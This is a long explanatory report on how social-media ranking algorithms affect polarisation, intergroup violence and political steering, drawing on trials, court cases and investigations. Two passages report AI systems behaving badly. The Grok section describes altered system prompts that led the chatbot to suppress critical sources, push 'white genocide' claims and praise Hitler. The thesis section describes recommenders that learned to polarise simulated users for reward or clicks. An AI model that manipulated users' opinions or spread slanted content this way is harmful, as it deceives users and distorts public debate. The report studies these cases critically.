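A feed may also change how hostile people think others are without making them more hostile themselves. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it.

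People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from other people's.

The trial provides stronger evidence than earlier research that ranking can make a community look more hostile than it is. But Bluesky's users lean left, so many participants were probably judging the hostility of people on their own side. The trial therefore doesn't establish that ranking makes people overestimate their opponents' hostility.

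### Why the results differ

Researchers had much less political content to change on Facebook in 2020 than on X in 2024. Nyhan and colleagues found that posts about politics made up 6.9 per cent of what the median American adult saw on Facebook. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, political posts made up an average of 32 per cent of what participants saw on X, and hostile ones alone made up 10.6 per cent. These shares were high partly because the trial excluded people whose feeds were less than 5 per cent political. The trial's treatment removed most of the hostile posts, whereas Meta's chronological feed showed people less uncivil content but more political content, and those two changes may have offset each other.

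A smaller change in exposure may also explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation on X. In Milli and colleagues' audit, political tweets were only about a sixth less likely to be hostile in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one, a far smaller reduction than the 91 per cent in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. If feelings change in proportion to exposure, this reduction would warm people's feelings towards the other party by only about 0.4 degrees, which Gauthier and colleagues would probably have missed. However, Piccardi and colleagues' other experiment would imply a larger effect, because a 23 per cent increase in exposure cooled feelings by 2.48 degrees.

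Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. Americans have usually held their feelings about the two parties for years, but in the summer of 2023 the criminal cases against Trump were new and the war in Ukraine was still changing. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and affective polarisation may be too rigid to shift in a short trial. But they also compare their study with that of Piccardi and colleagues, who designed a feed to change hostility and did change it in a week. So it seems a feed can change feelings about the other party, at least briefly, if it targets them strongly.

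The trials also covered different companies, periods and rankings. In 2023, X promoted conservative posts, including to Democrats, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. A platform that promoted content from both sides might push each group in its own direction, or have little effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five alternative rankings across three platforms for six months in 2024. The rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of only 0.03 SD, so a longer trial doesn't necessarily find a larger effect.

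Even removing a platform altogether has had modest effects in trials. In 2018, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for a month and found a 0.16 SD drop in an index of political polarisation. But much of the drop came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party. Participants' feelings towards the parties did not change significantly.

### What a trial of individuals can't measure

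All of these trials randomised individuals, so they can't measure how a ranking changes a whole community. A person whose feed changes still talks to friends whose feeds haven't, and reads posts by people who write for the usual algorithm. If a new ranking for everyone would also change what those people say and post, the trials miss that part of the ranking's effect.

Suppose that a new ranking directly makes each person 1 degree colder towards the other party, and that people also pick up half of any average change among their contacts (the numbers are invented). If everyone gets the new ranking, the average change h is:

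h = 1 + 0.5h, so h = 2

Now suppose that a random half of the community gets the new ranking and that everyone's contacts are an even mix of both groups. The average change is then:

h = 0.5 + 0.5h, so h = 1

People with the new ranking become 1.5 degrees colder, 1 degree directly and 0.5 through their contacts. People in the control group become 0.5 degrees colder through their contacts. The trial's estimate is the difference between the two groups, which is 1 degree. Giving everyone the new ranking would make them 2 degrees colder, so the estimate is half the effect on the community. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this underestimate.

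More generally, if the direct effect is d and people pick up a share s of their contacts' average change, the full effect is d/(1 − s). When s is 0.9, the full effect is ten times what the trial measures. When s is 0, the two are equal. If people react against their contacts' hostility, s is negative and the trial overstates the full effect. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a trial of individuals, because it measures d in all of them.

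The formula also leaves out changes in what people post. As Clementson argued, a short experiment on some users would miss most of these changes. Nyhan and colleagues' sample was about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, too few for any politician or publisher to write differently to suit them.

So the small effects in these trials don't rule out large effects on a community, but they aren't evidence for them either. Other evidence suggests that social media is not the main cause of polarisation in the United States. Affective polarisation had been growing there for about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries have seen no similar rise. This limits how much feeds could have contributed to the long-term trend, but even a small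 contribution could harm a community.

### Randomising whole communities

A better design would randomise communities instead of individuals. A platform could choose, say, 60 towns whose residents mostly interact with each other, and give every user in half of them a new feed ranking for a year. Researchers would compare the towns, including residents who don't use the platform, since they might be affected through people who do.

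The platform could also vary the share of users who get the new ranking, for example 0 per cent in some towns, 50 per cent in others and 100 per cent in the rest. If users in the 50 per cent towns who kept the old ranking changed more than users in the 0 per cent towns, the difference would measure what they had picked up from others. In the invented example, this difference would be the 0.5 degrees that an ordinary trial leaves out.

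This kind of trial needs far more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other and so each one adds less information. With m people surveyed per town and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the sample must be larger by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If researchers survey 1,000 people per town and the correlation within towns is only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a sample of 23,000 would be about as informative as 2,100 people randomised individually. Surveying fewer people in more towns would help, but only a platform could change the feeds of so many communities.

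Randomising by town also can't show how national politicians and publishers adapt, because most of their audience would still have the old ranking. To measure that, a platform would have to randomise entire countries or language communities, perhaps by introducing a planned change in a random order over a year or two. There are few countries to compare, and an election or a war in one of them could hide the effect of the ranking. Switching the ranking on and off repeatedly in the same country would produce more comparisons, but if people keep following the accounts they found during an "on" period, its effects would continue into the next "off" period.

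Consent is also harder to obtain. Participants in the Meta, X and Bluesky trials agreed to take part, but a town can't consent for each of its residents, and those who refused would still be affected by their neighbours. Platforms already change rankings for whole countries without asking, so the same objection applies to their ordinary practice. A random rollout would at least let people learn how the change had affected them.

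CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world experiments on platform features generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension lets researchers change individuals' feeds without that collaboration, but it can't change the feeds of an entire town because it works only for volunteers who install it and use X on a computer.

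## Have ranking algorithms contributed to violence between communities?

Ranking algorithms may have contributed to violence between communities, but nobody has measured how much. People often confuse three claims: that hatred spread on social media before the violence, that access to a platform made violence more common, and that the platform's ranking did so. Plenty of evidence shows that hatred spread, and several studies suggest that access increased violence. Neither finding shows that ranking contributed, because people can also spread hatred through groups, private messages and accounts that users choose to follow.

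The field experiments on American feeds can't settle the question because they measured opinions and feelings, and violence is too rare to show up among a few thousand volunteers.

### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State. They killed thousands of people, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022).

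Hatred of the Rohingya was common on Facebook at the time. On 1 September 2017 the head of the military, Min Aung Hlaing, posted that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race". More than 1,000 people shared another post that called a human rights defender a traitor, and commenters called for his death. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analyses the military's role in spreading such material through 43 Facebook pages, which the company removed in August 2018.

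The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) called the role of social media "significant". The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had earlier told reporters that social media played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). But the mission did not investigate ranking algorithms, and one of its members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty International that it had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked at the time. The mission recommended an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

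Amnesty International took up the question with interviews and with internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked. It concluded that the algorithms had promoted incitement and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Its evidence about ranking in Myanmar before the attacks comes mainly from people who were watching Facebook there:

- After deadly riots in the city of Mandalay in 2014, activists and Facebook released stickers that users could put on hateful posts to promote peace. The activists noticed that the stickers seemed to make the posts more visible, apparently because the algorithm counted them as engagement.
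- A foreign aid worker remembered that the most hateful posts and comments seemed to get the most prominence in 2017, and that nobody promoting calm appeared in the feed.
- A 2018 study by Victoire Rio, a digital rights specialist, found that accounts believed to belong to the military and to radical Buddhist groups used clickbait headlines and asked for likes and shares, apparently to reach more people's feeds.

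The sticker story describes the same fault as Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, but that score was introduced in 2018, after the attacks on the Rohingya, so it can't explain them. The witnesses also couldn't know what a feed without ranking would have looked like. A feed could be full of hatred simply because people were posting a lot of it.

The leaked documents contain firmer numbers, but for other places or later years. In a 2016 presentation that also covered German political groups, Facebook's researchers attributed 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups to the company's recommendations. In 2020, the company investigated a video in Myanmar by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya figure whom it had supposedly banned two years earlier. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when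 one ends.

That figure shows that Facebook's system was recommending the video, but the video might have lost less than 70 per cent of its audience without recommendations, since some viewers might have found it through friends or groups. Chaining was also a normal way to watch videos in Myanmar. The same document puts chaining's share of all viewing time at 40 per cent in one place and 53 per cent in another. Views and viewing time are different measures, but Wirathu's video seems to have depended on recommendations only somewhat more than the average video did.

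Some of the incitement in 2017 probably did not depend on ranking algorithms, because people could forward it to each other whatever their feeds showed. That September, one chain message warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and another gave Muslims the same warning about Buddhists. The messages reportedly led mobs to attack Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. Rio suspected that the senders had found their targets in religious Facebook groups, so Facebook's group recommendations might have contributed indirectly.

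Ranking is harder to connect to the main attacks, because security forces carried them out and their commanders could have ordered them without Facebook. Amnesty International argues that because hateful posts seemed to be everywhere, people thought the whole country agreed with them, and that this built support for the military's operations. This is plausible, and the Bluesky trial found that ranking can make a community look more hostile than it is. But no one has shown that the military would have held back if the public had been less hostile.

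Meta has conceded less than its critics claim. When the UN mission published its report, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", as the law blog Opinio Juris noted in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). Later that year, it said it hadn't done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. In both statements, the company admitted failing to stop other people's abuse, but not promoting it. When Amnesty International asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms amplifying hatred, the company declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

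### The Kenyan case over the war in Tigray

Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research organisation, are suing Meta in Kenya over Facebook's alleged role in the war in northern Ethiopia from November 2020 to November 2022. They argue that Facebook's recommendation systems prioritised and promoted hateful and dangerous posts, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024). Meareg alleges that attackers killed his father, Meareg Amare, in 2021 after threatening posts appeared on Facebook. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that the petitioners want a $2.4 billion fund for victims.

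Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in the country. The High Court rejected this in April 2025, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). Justice Lawrence Mugambi wrote that the petition "raises pertinent matters deserving of serious consideration", as quoted in The Standard's *Kenya court clears Facebook lawsuit over Tigray conflict*.

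The ruling decided only that the court could hear the case, and no judgment on the petitioners' main claims appears to have followed. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Kenyan court postponed rulings in two separate cases against Meta, brought by former content moderators.

The petitioners could win without settling whether ranking contributed to the violence. Mugambi based jurisdiction on the actions of content moderators in Kenya, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*. A court could therefore hold Meta responsible for leaving threats online without deciding how people came to see them. To show that ranking contributed to Meareg Amare's death, the petitioners would need evidence that it brought the threats to people who would not otherwise have seen them, and that this made the killing more likely.

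### Places with more and less social media

Economists have compared violence in places where people use social media more and less. Places with many users also tend to differ in other ways, such as having larger minorities for attackers to target, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The economists therefore looked for chance events that changed how much people used a platform but had no other obvious connection to violence.

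In Germany, the accidents were technical failures. Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015 in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*. Two-thirds were damage to property, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. They measured how heated the subject was on Facebook each week by counting posts that mentioned refugees on the national page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They measured each municipality's exposure by the share of its population active on that page.

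In an invented example of this comparison, a town with many Facebook users has 4 attacks per 100 quiet weeks and a town with few has 2. In heated weeks, the rates rise to 9 and 4. The increase is 5 in the first town and 2 in the second, so heavy Facebook use is associated with 3 extra attacks per 100 heated weeks. If the rates are only 6 and 4 in heated weeks when Facebook is down, both have risen by 2 and there are no extra attacks.

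The real data followed this pattern. Between weeks of low and high tension, which differed by about 123 posts, attacks rose more in municipalities with more AfD page users. One standard deviation more users was associated with an additional rise equal to 35 per cent of the average attack rate, or a little over a quarter with all controls included. The link disappeared during national Facebook outages and local internet outages. This makes it unlikely that the attacks were merely causing the posts, since an outage would then have reduced the posting but not the attacks.

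The AfD's local vote share did not explain the pattern either. The link also appeared when Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use by activity on the page of the chocolate spread Nutella, which has fans of all political views. They argue only that Facebook can spread existing hatred, not that it creates hatred from nothing.

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2022) uses a chance event in Twitter's early growth to study its effect on violence in the United States. Twitter took off at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and the home counties of people who joined during the festival still had more Twitter users years later. The paper uses the number of these early users in each county as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects violence only through its effect on Twitter use. Because festival-goers may come from unusual places, it also controls for the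 number of the festival's followers who had joined Twitter before the festival.

Anti-Muslim hate crimes doubled across the country after the 2016 presidential primaries. The increase was 32 per cent larger in counties with one standard deviation more Twitter use. Before Donald Trump's campaign, hate crimes had followed a similar trend in counties with more festival users and those with fewer, which supports the use of the instrument. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) reproduced the 32 per cent figure in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, which confirms the calculation. The assumption behind the instrument still rests on the researchers' indirect checks.

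Trump's own tweets about Muslims also predicted more hate crimes over the following days. Trump tweeted more about Muslims on days he played golf, so Müller and Schwarz used those days to separate the effect of the tweets from that of the news. Tweets linked to golf predicted hate crimes too, but they also predicted more coverage of Muslims on cable news, so some attackers may have been responding to television.

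Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network much like Facebook, while studying at Saint Petersburg State University in 2006. The first users came from the university and brought in friends and relatives from their home towns, so VK's early spread depended partly on where Durov's classmates happened to come from. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) used the number of his fellow students from each of 625 cities as an instrument for VK use in 2011. It controlled for the numbers of older and younger students from each city, since some cities always send more people to that university.

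VK had no consistent effect on hate crime in the average city, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed, which the researchers measured by the vote for the nationalist party Rodina in 2003. Where that vote was highest, 10 per cent more VK users led to 21.7 per cent more hate crimes between 2007 and 2015, while the effect was close to zero where the vote was lowest. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already wanted to commit violence find each other.

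Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities about whether they felt "annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". Because people might lie, the researchers gave half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus this one, and asked only how many they agreed with. The difference between the two averages implies that about 38 per cent agreed with the hostile statement, compared with 33 per cent when asked directly. The researchers estimate that 10 per cent more VK users raised the indirectly measured share by 9.5 percentage points, which seems too large to take literally. They found no such increase in the share who agreed when asked directly.

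These studies make a good case that access to social media can increase hate crime where hostility is already common, but they can't isolate the effect of ranking. An outage cuts off ranked posts, groups and private messages at the same time, and the American and Russian studies compare places with more and fewer users of the same platform. The mathematical model that Bursztyn and colleagues use to explain their results contains no ranking. In it, social media changes people's views by making it easier to meet others who share them.

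Evidence from a German law comes a little closer to testing the effect of ranking, because the law changed what people saw on social media but not their access to it. It threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove clearly illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. If removing hateful posts reduces violence, a ranking algorithm that shows them to more people could plausibly increase it. But the study doesn't test this directly, because the law didn't change how platforms ranked posts.

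### Leaving Facebook in divided societies

Access to Facebook can also improve relations between groups. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers asked a random half of their participants to deactivate Facebook for the week around 11 July 2019, when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide and people argue about the war more than usual. Those who left Facebook thought less of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

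The effect seemed to come mainly from people in areas where nearly everyone belonged to one ethnic group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they came across ordinary people from the other groups. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the surprising result, so it needed a fresh test.

The test in Cyprus gave only partial support. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, found that leaving Facebook had no overall effect on attitudes to the other group. The effect again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were, but only among the 2021 participants. In France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found that deactivation had almost no effect on how people felt about citizens of North African and other African backgrounds.

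These results don't contradict the studies of hate crime. Facebook could make most people slightly friendlier to their neighbours while helping a few violent people to organise. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would join an attack if they found accomplices. The Bosnian experiment contacted 521 people, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it would have included no such person, whereas the hate-crime studies count the crimes these people commit.

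The deactivation experiments don't isolate ranking either, because people who left Facebook lost their friends' posts, their groups and the news along with the algorithm. If the Bosnian result is right, a less divisive ranking might do more good than persuading people to leave, because it could preserve contact between communities while removing some of the hostility. No one has tested that in a divided society.

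### Records that could isolate ranking

Platforms hold most of the missing evidence. For each inciting post before an attack, researchers could use their records to find how many people in the area saw it and whether it reached them through a friend, a group, a message or a recommendation. If a platform had also kept the list of posts it could have shown each person, researchers could work out what a chronological feed would have contained. Comparing that feed with what people actually saw would give an estimate of how much exposure the ranking added, but the estimate would leave out the ranking's effect on what people wrote and whom they followed.

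Researchers would then need to know how much violence that exposure caused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ranking raised the views of inciting posts in a district from 100,000 to 150,000, and that every 10 per cent cut in views reduced attacks by 2 per cent. A chronological feed would cut views by a third and attacks by about 7 per cent. The effect on attacks could be larger if the additional views went to people who were unusually easy to incite. Sidoti believes Facebook's algorithms direct inflammatory material to such people, and researchers could use the platform's records to test this too.

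A trial that randomly assigned whole communities to different ranking algorithms would give a more direct answer. Showing people more incitement would be unethical, so the trial would have to test a ranking that showed them less. It would also need many districts, because incidents are rare. Even at the height of Germany's refugee crisis, the average municipality had one anti-refugee incident about every 149 weeks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall, the trial would need about 2,800 incidents in total, nearly as many as Germany recorded in two years. It would need more if attacks came in waves, as they usually do.

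A platform could learn something sooner from ranking changes it has already made than from a new experiment, provided it recorded when and where it made them. An experiment would come too late for Myanmar and Ethiopia, so whether we can learn if ranking contributed to the violence there depends on whether Meta still has its records from those years and whether the company or a court makes them available.

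## Can owners and governments steer a community through its algorithms?

Whoever controls a platform's algorithm can steer what its users see, and some owners have done so. This is hard to prove from outside, because a deliberate push and a surge of public interest can have the same effect on view counts. As with the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia, the platforms hold most of the records needed to determine the cause.

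### What a controller can change

The simplest way to steer a community is to change the ranking weights, as Facebook did in November 2020 when it gave more weight to its secret score for news publishers. A controller can boost chosen accounts by raising the scores of all their posts. With a chatbot, the controller can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. The controller can also select the data from which a ranker or chatbot learns, in which case no single line of code or text would show the change.

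Suppose a feed gives the owner's post a score of 0.20 and someone else's post 0.26 (the numbers are invented). If the owner has engineers multiply the scores of the owner's posts by 1.5, the first post scores 0.30 and ranks above the other. More people see it, so more people reply and follow the account. The ranker learns from those responses and predicts more engagement for the owner's next post, even if the engineers have since removed the multiplier. To an outsider, the account looks the same as one whose audience grew because it was in the news.

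Published code helps outsiders only a little in telling a boost from ordinary optimisation. X released its weights in August 2026, but outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it released, or tell from the weights what the model has learned from its training data. An investigator would need the predictions for individual posts, the formula in use that day and a log of who had changed it.

### Musk's account in July 2024

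Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, reportedly had his own posts boosted in 2023. According to Graham and Andrejevic (2024), about 80 engineers worked on this after a post by Joe Biden about the Super Bowl outperformed one of Musk's. Musk seemed to confirm the story by posting a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

Graham and Andrejevic then asked whether something similar had happened before the 2024 presidential election. They collected views, reposts and likes from 1 January to 25 October 2024 for Musk's account and other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump Jr, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. To find when Musk's numbers changed, they used a cumulative sum test, which keeps a running total of how far each figure is above or below the average. The total falls while the figures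 are below average and rises while they are above it, so its turning point marks the change. For Musk, that point was around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump.

| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk's account | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the comparison accounts' rise from Musk's, put Musk's advantage at about 6.4 million extra views per post. That figure exaggerates his advantage because he started so far ahead. The published figures imply that his posts averaged about 4.8 million views before the break and the other accounts' about 350,000. If both had risen by the same 57 per cent, the method would still have shown 2.5 million extra views for Musk. Percentage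 growth is a fairer measure, and Musk's was about 2.4 times the others'.

A second analysis compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. Engagement changed for both groups around 14 July. The Republican accounts already had more views, and they gained about 950,000 more after the change, but reposts did not differ significantly between the two groups.

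The obvious rival explanation is the attempt to assassinate Trump on 13 July. Musk endorsed Trump the same day, so the timing can't distinguish a change in the algorithm from a surge of interest in the two men. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the researchers' technical report never mentions the attack. It also notes that the five Democratic accounts belonged to politicians and the five Republican ones to commentators and Donald Trump Jr, who may attract attention in different ways. X's public code couldn't show whether the algorithm had changed, because the company had not updated that code since July 2023.

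Reposts per view rose by about 60 per cent for the comparison accounts and 40 per cent for Musk, which suggests that people became more interested in political posts. If X had only shown posts to more people, reposts per view would probably have fallen, because the extra viewers would have been less interested. Musk's smaller rise could reflect a boost that pushed his posts to people who didn't care for them, or an influx of casual visitors who had seen him on the news.

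Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the report for Iyer's article, said it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm". Twitter's ranking already leaned right before Musk owned it. Graham cites a 2022 study in which the platform amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. So a conservative tilt on X is not in itself evidence that Musk ordered it. This applies to the tilt that Gauthier and colleagues linked to a shift in users' opinions in 2023.

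### The French investigation

Criminal investigators can demand records that academics can't get. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2025 after two complaints about biased algorithms, according to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026). Eric Bothorel, a centrist member of parliament, complained of "reduced diversity of voices and options" and of Musk's personal interventions on the platform. The head of a public cybersecurity body made the other complaint.

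X called Bothorel's accusation "completely false" and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm or real-time data. Courthouse News' *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025) reported that X claimed a legal right to refuse. X also objected to David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, two of the experts it said the authorities had chosen, because both had worked on a project to help people leave X. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the algorithm from other experts a court could appoint.

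Prosecutors then expanded the case well beyond ranking, adding suspected offences involving child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. The last two were connected with Grok, the chatbot built into X. On 3 February 2026, French police searched X's Paris offices with Europol present. X denied wrongdoing and called the search an "abusive judicial act" (Borowski, 2026, *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts?*). Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews on 20 April. The US Department of Justice reportedly declined to help the French investigators.

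On 6 May the Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Their announcement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine groups of suspected offences. Only one, falsifying the operation of a data-processing system as part of an organised group, clearly covers the claim that someone tampered with the ranking. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a status short of conviction for suspects against whom there is substantial evidence. If they failed to appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect (Internazionale, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

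The judges do not appear to have announced a decision on that request. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in late August, in a forthcoming book. In October the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders to shape domestic debates (Daily Sabah, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). Barrot's complaint was about how Musk uses X's reach, which doesn't require tampering with the ranking. So far, neither the prosecutors nor a court has published evidence that X adjusted its ranking to influence French politics.

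### Grok's instructions

A crude change to a chatbot's instructions is easier to catch, because anyone can read the answers. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. Both times, xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt, according to The Decoder (2025).

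In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the May change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. The company did not name the person responsible. Some people suspected Musk because he had made similar claims about South Africa, but no public evidence connects him to the change. If xAI's account is true, an employee with access to the prompt can steer a chatbot without the owner's approval.

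xAI promised tighter controls and began publishing Grok's prompts. This proved useful in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and that the company then deleted the line. This time the instruction was official, though xAI presumably didn't intend the result.

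These cases probably make steering look easier to detect than it is. People noticed the May change within hours because Grok raised South Africa in unrelated conversations. They would have been much slower to notice an instruction to describe one party's policies a little more warmly. Published prompts also don't reveal the training data, which a company could use to produce the same slant without writing any instruction.

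### Who controls TikTok?

TikTok's original owner, ByteDance, is a Chinese company, and Chinese law can require companies to assist the state's intelligence services. In April 2024 the United States passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, partly because officials feared that China could secretly use the app's recommendation algorithm to influence Americans.

The best-known evidence of state influence comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation. In 2023 it compared the number of posts under various hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The ratio of TikTok posts to Instagram posts was much lower for subjects that China's government finds sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and Tiananmen Square, than for other political subjects. In a later study, its researchers searched for such subjects from new accounts, and TikTok returned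 less material critical of China than Instagram or YouTube did.

Critics replied that Instagram is years older and had accumulated posts about events from before most people used TikTok. Hashtag counts also measure what people post and moderators leave up, not what the algorithm recommends. The searches avoid some of these problems, but TikTok's users, its moderators or accounts that flood the subject with cheerful travel clips could still cause a lack of critical videos without an order from Beijing.

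The American government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the danger of China collecting Americans' data, and did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have justified the law on its own. On the separate question of American party politics, Pixel Envy wrote in late 2024 that TikTok had "no demonstrated partisan political influence".

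In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Its main investors are the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, while ByteDance keeps just under 20 per cent. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The takeover should reduce China's influence over the feed, but it gives the same power to the new owners, one of them backed by another state, and outsiders are no better able to check how they use it.

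### Training a recommender to move opinions

All of these cases involve people changing a rule or an instruction by hand. A controller could instead train a recommender to produce chosen opinions and leave the method to the algorithm. Sparr tested this on simulated users in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022). Sparr made a shift in opinion part of the recommender's goal, whereas the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation had learned to polarise users because doing so earned clicks.

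Each simulated user had a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). At each step, the recommender chose an item from one of seven categories, from far left to far right. Items less than half the scale away from a user's position pulled the user towards them, and more distant items pushed the user away. Items had more influence on users who had already clicked a lot. Users who rarely clicked grew dissatisfied and might leave. The recommender had no data on users' positions, only its last 100 recommendations and whether the user had clicked on them.

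Sparr used reinforcement learning to train three versions that differed only in which clicks earned a reward. One earned a point for any click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right items, and one only for clicks on items near the centre. All three lost a point when a user left. The table compares them with random recommendations and with a simple rule that tried different items for 25 steps and then repeated whichever category had drawn the most clicks.

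| Recommender | Share of items clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for extreme clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for moderate clicks | 51% | 23% |

The version rewarded for extreme clicks moved the users who stayed to positions of about −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed people slightly left or right of centre items they already agreed with, then moved on to more extreme ones once they were clicking regularly. It did worst with centrists, about half of whom left. The version rewarded for moderate clicks gathered most people around −0.25 and 0.25. Sparr suggests that moderating people was harder because items they disagree with push them further from the centre, which helps only the polarising version.

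Sparr considers the lost clicks and users a strong argument against deploying such systems. But the polarising version lost only one click per hundred items and three users per hundred, which an owner with political aims might readily accept. With losses this small, someone who monitored only clicks and departures could also easily miss the manipulation.

The simulation makes steering look easier than it would be with real people. Sparr invented the rules for clicking and opinion change without real user data, and the simulated users had no friends, no other sources of news and no suspicion of the feed. The simulation does show that the designer doesn't need a theory of persuasion, because the recommender learned a method of steering from a reward and enough simulated practice.

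### What would an elite want people to believe?

A controller who could move public opinion would still have to decide where to move it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this choice for an elite, meaning any group that sets policy and can pay to change public opinion. In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies and can adopt it only if at least half the public supports it. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next, because circumstances change at random. Each extra point of change in opinion costs more than the one before.

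An example with invented numbers shows why such an elite might prefer a divided public. Suppose getting its way in a given year is worth 1 unit to the elite, and moving public support by x percentage points costs x²/400 units, so a 20-point move costs 1 unit. The policy the elite wants now has 70 per cent support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next year.

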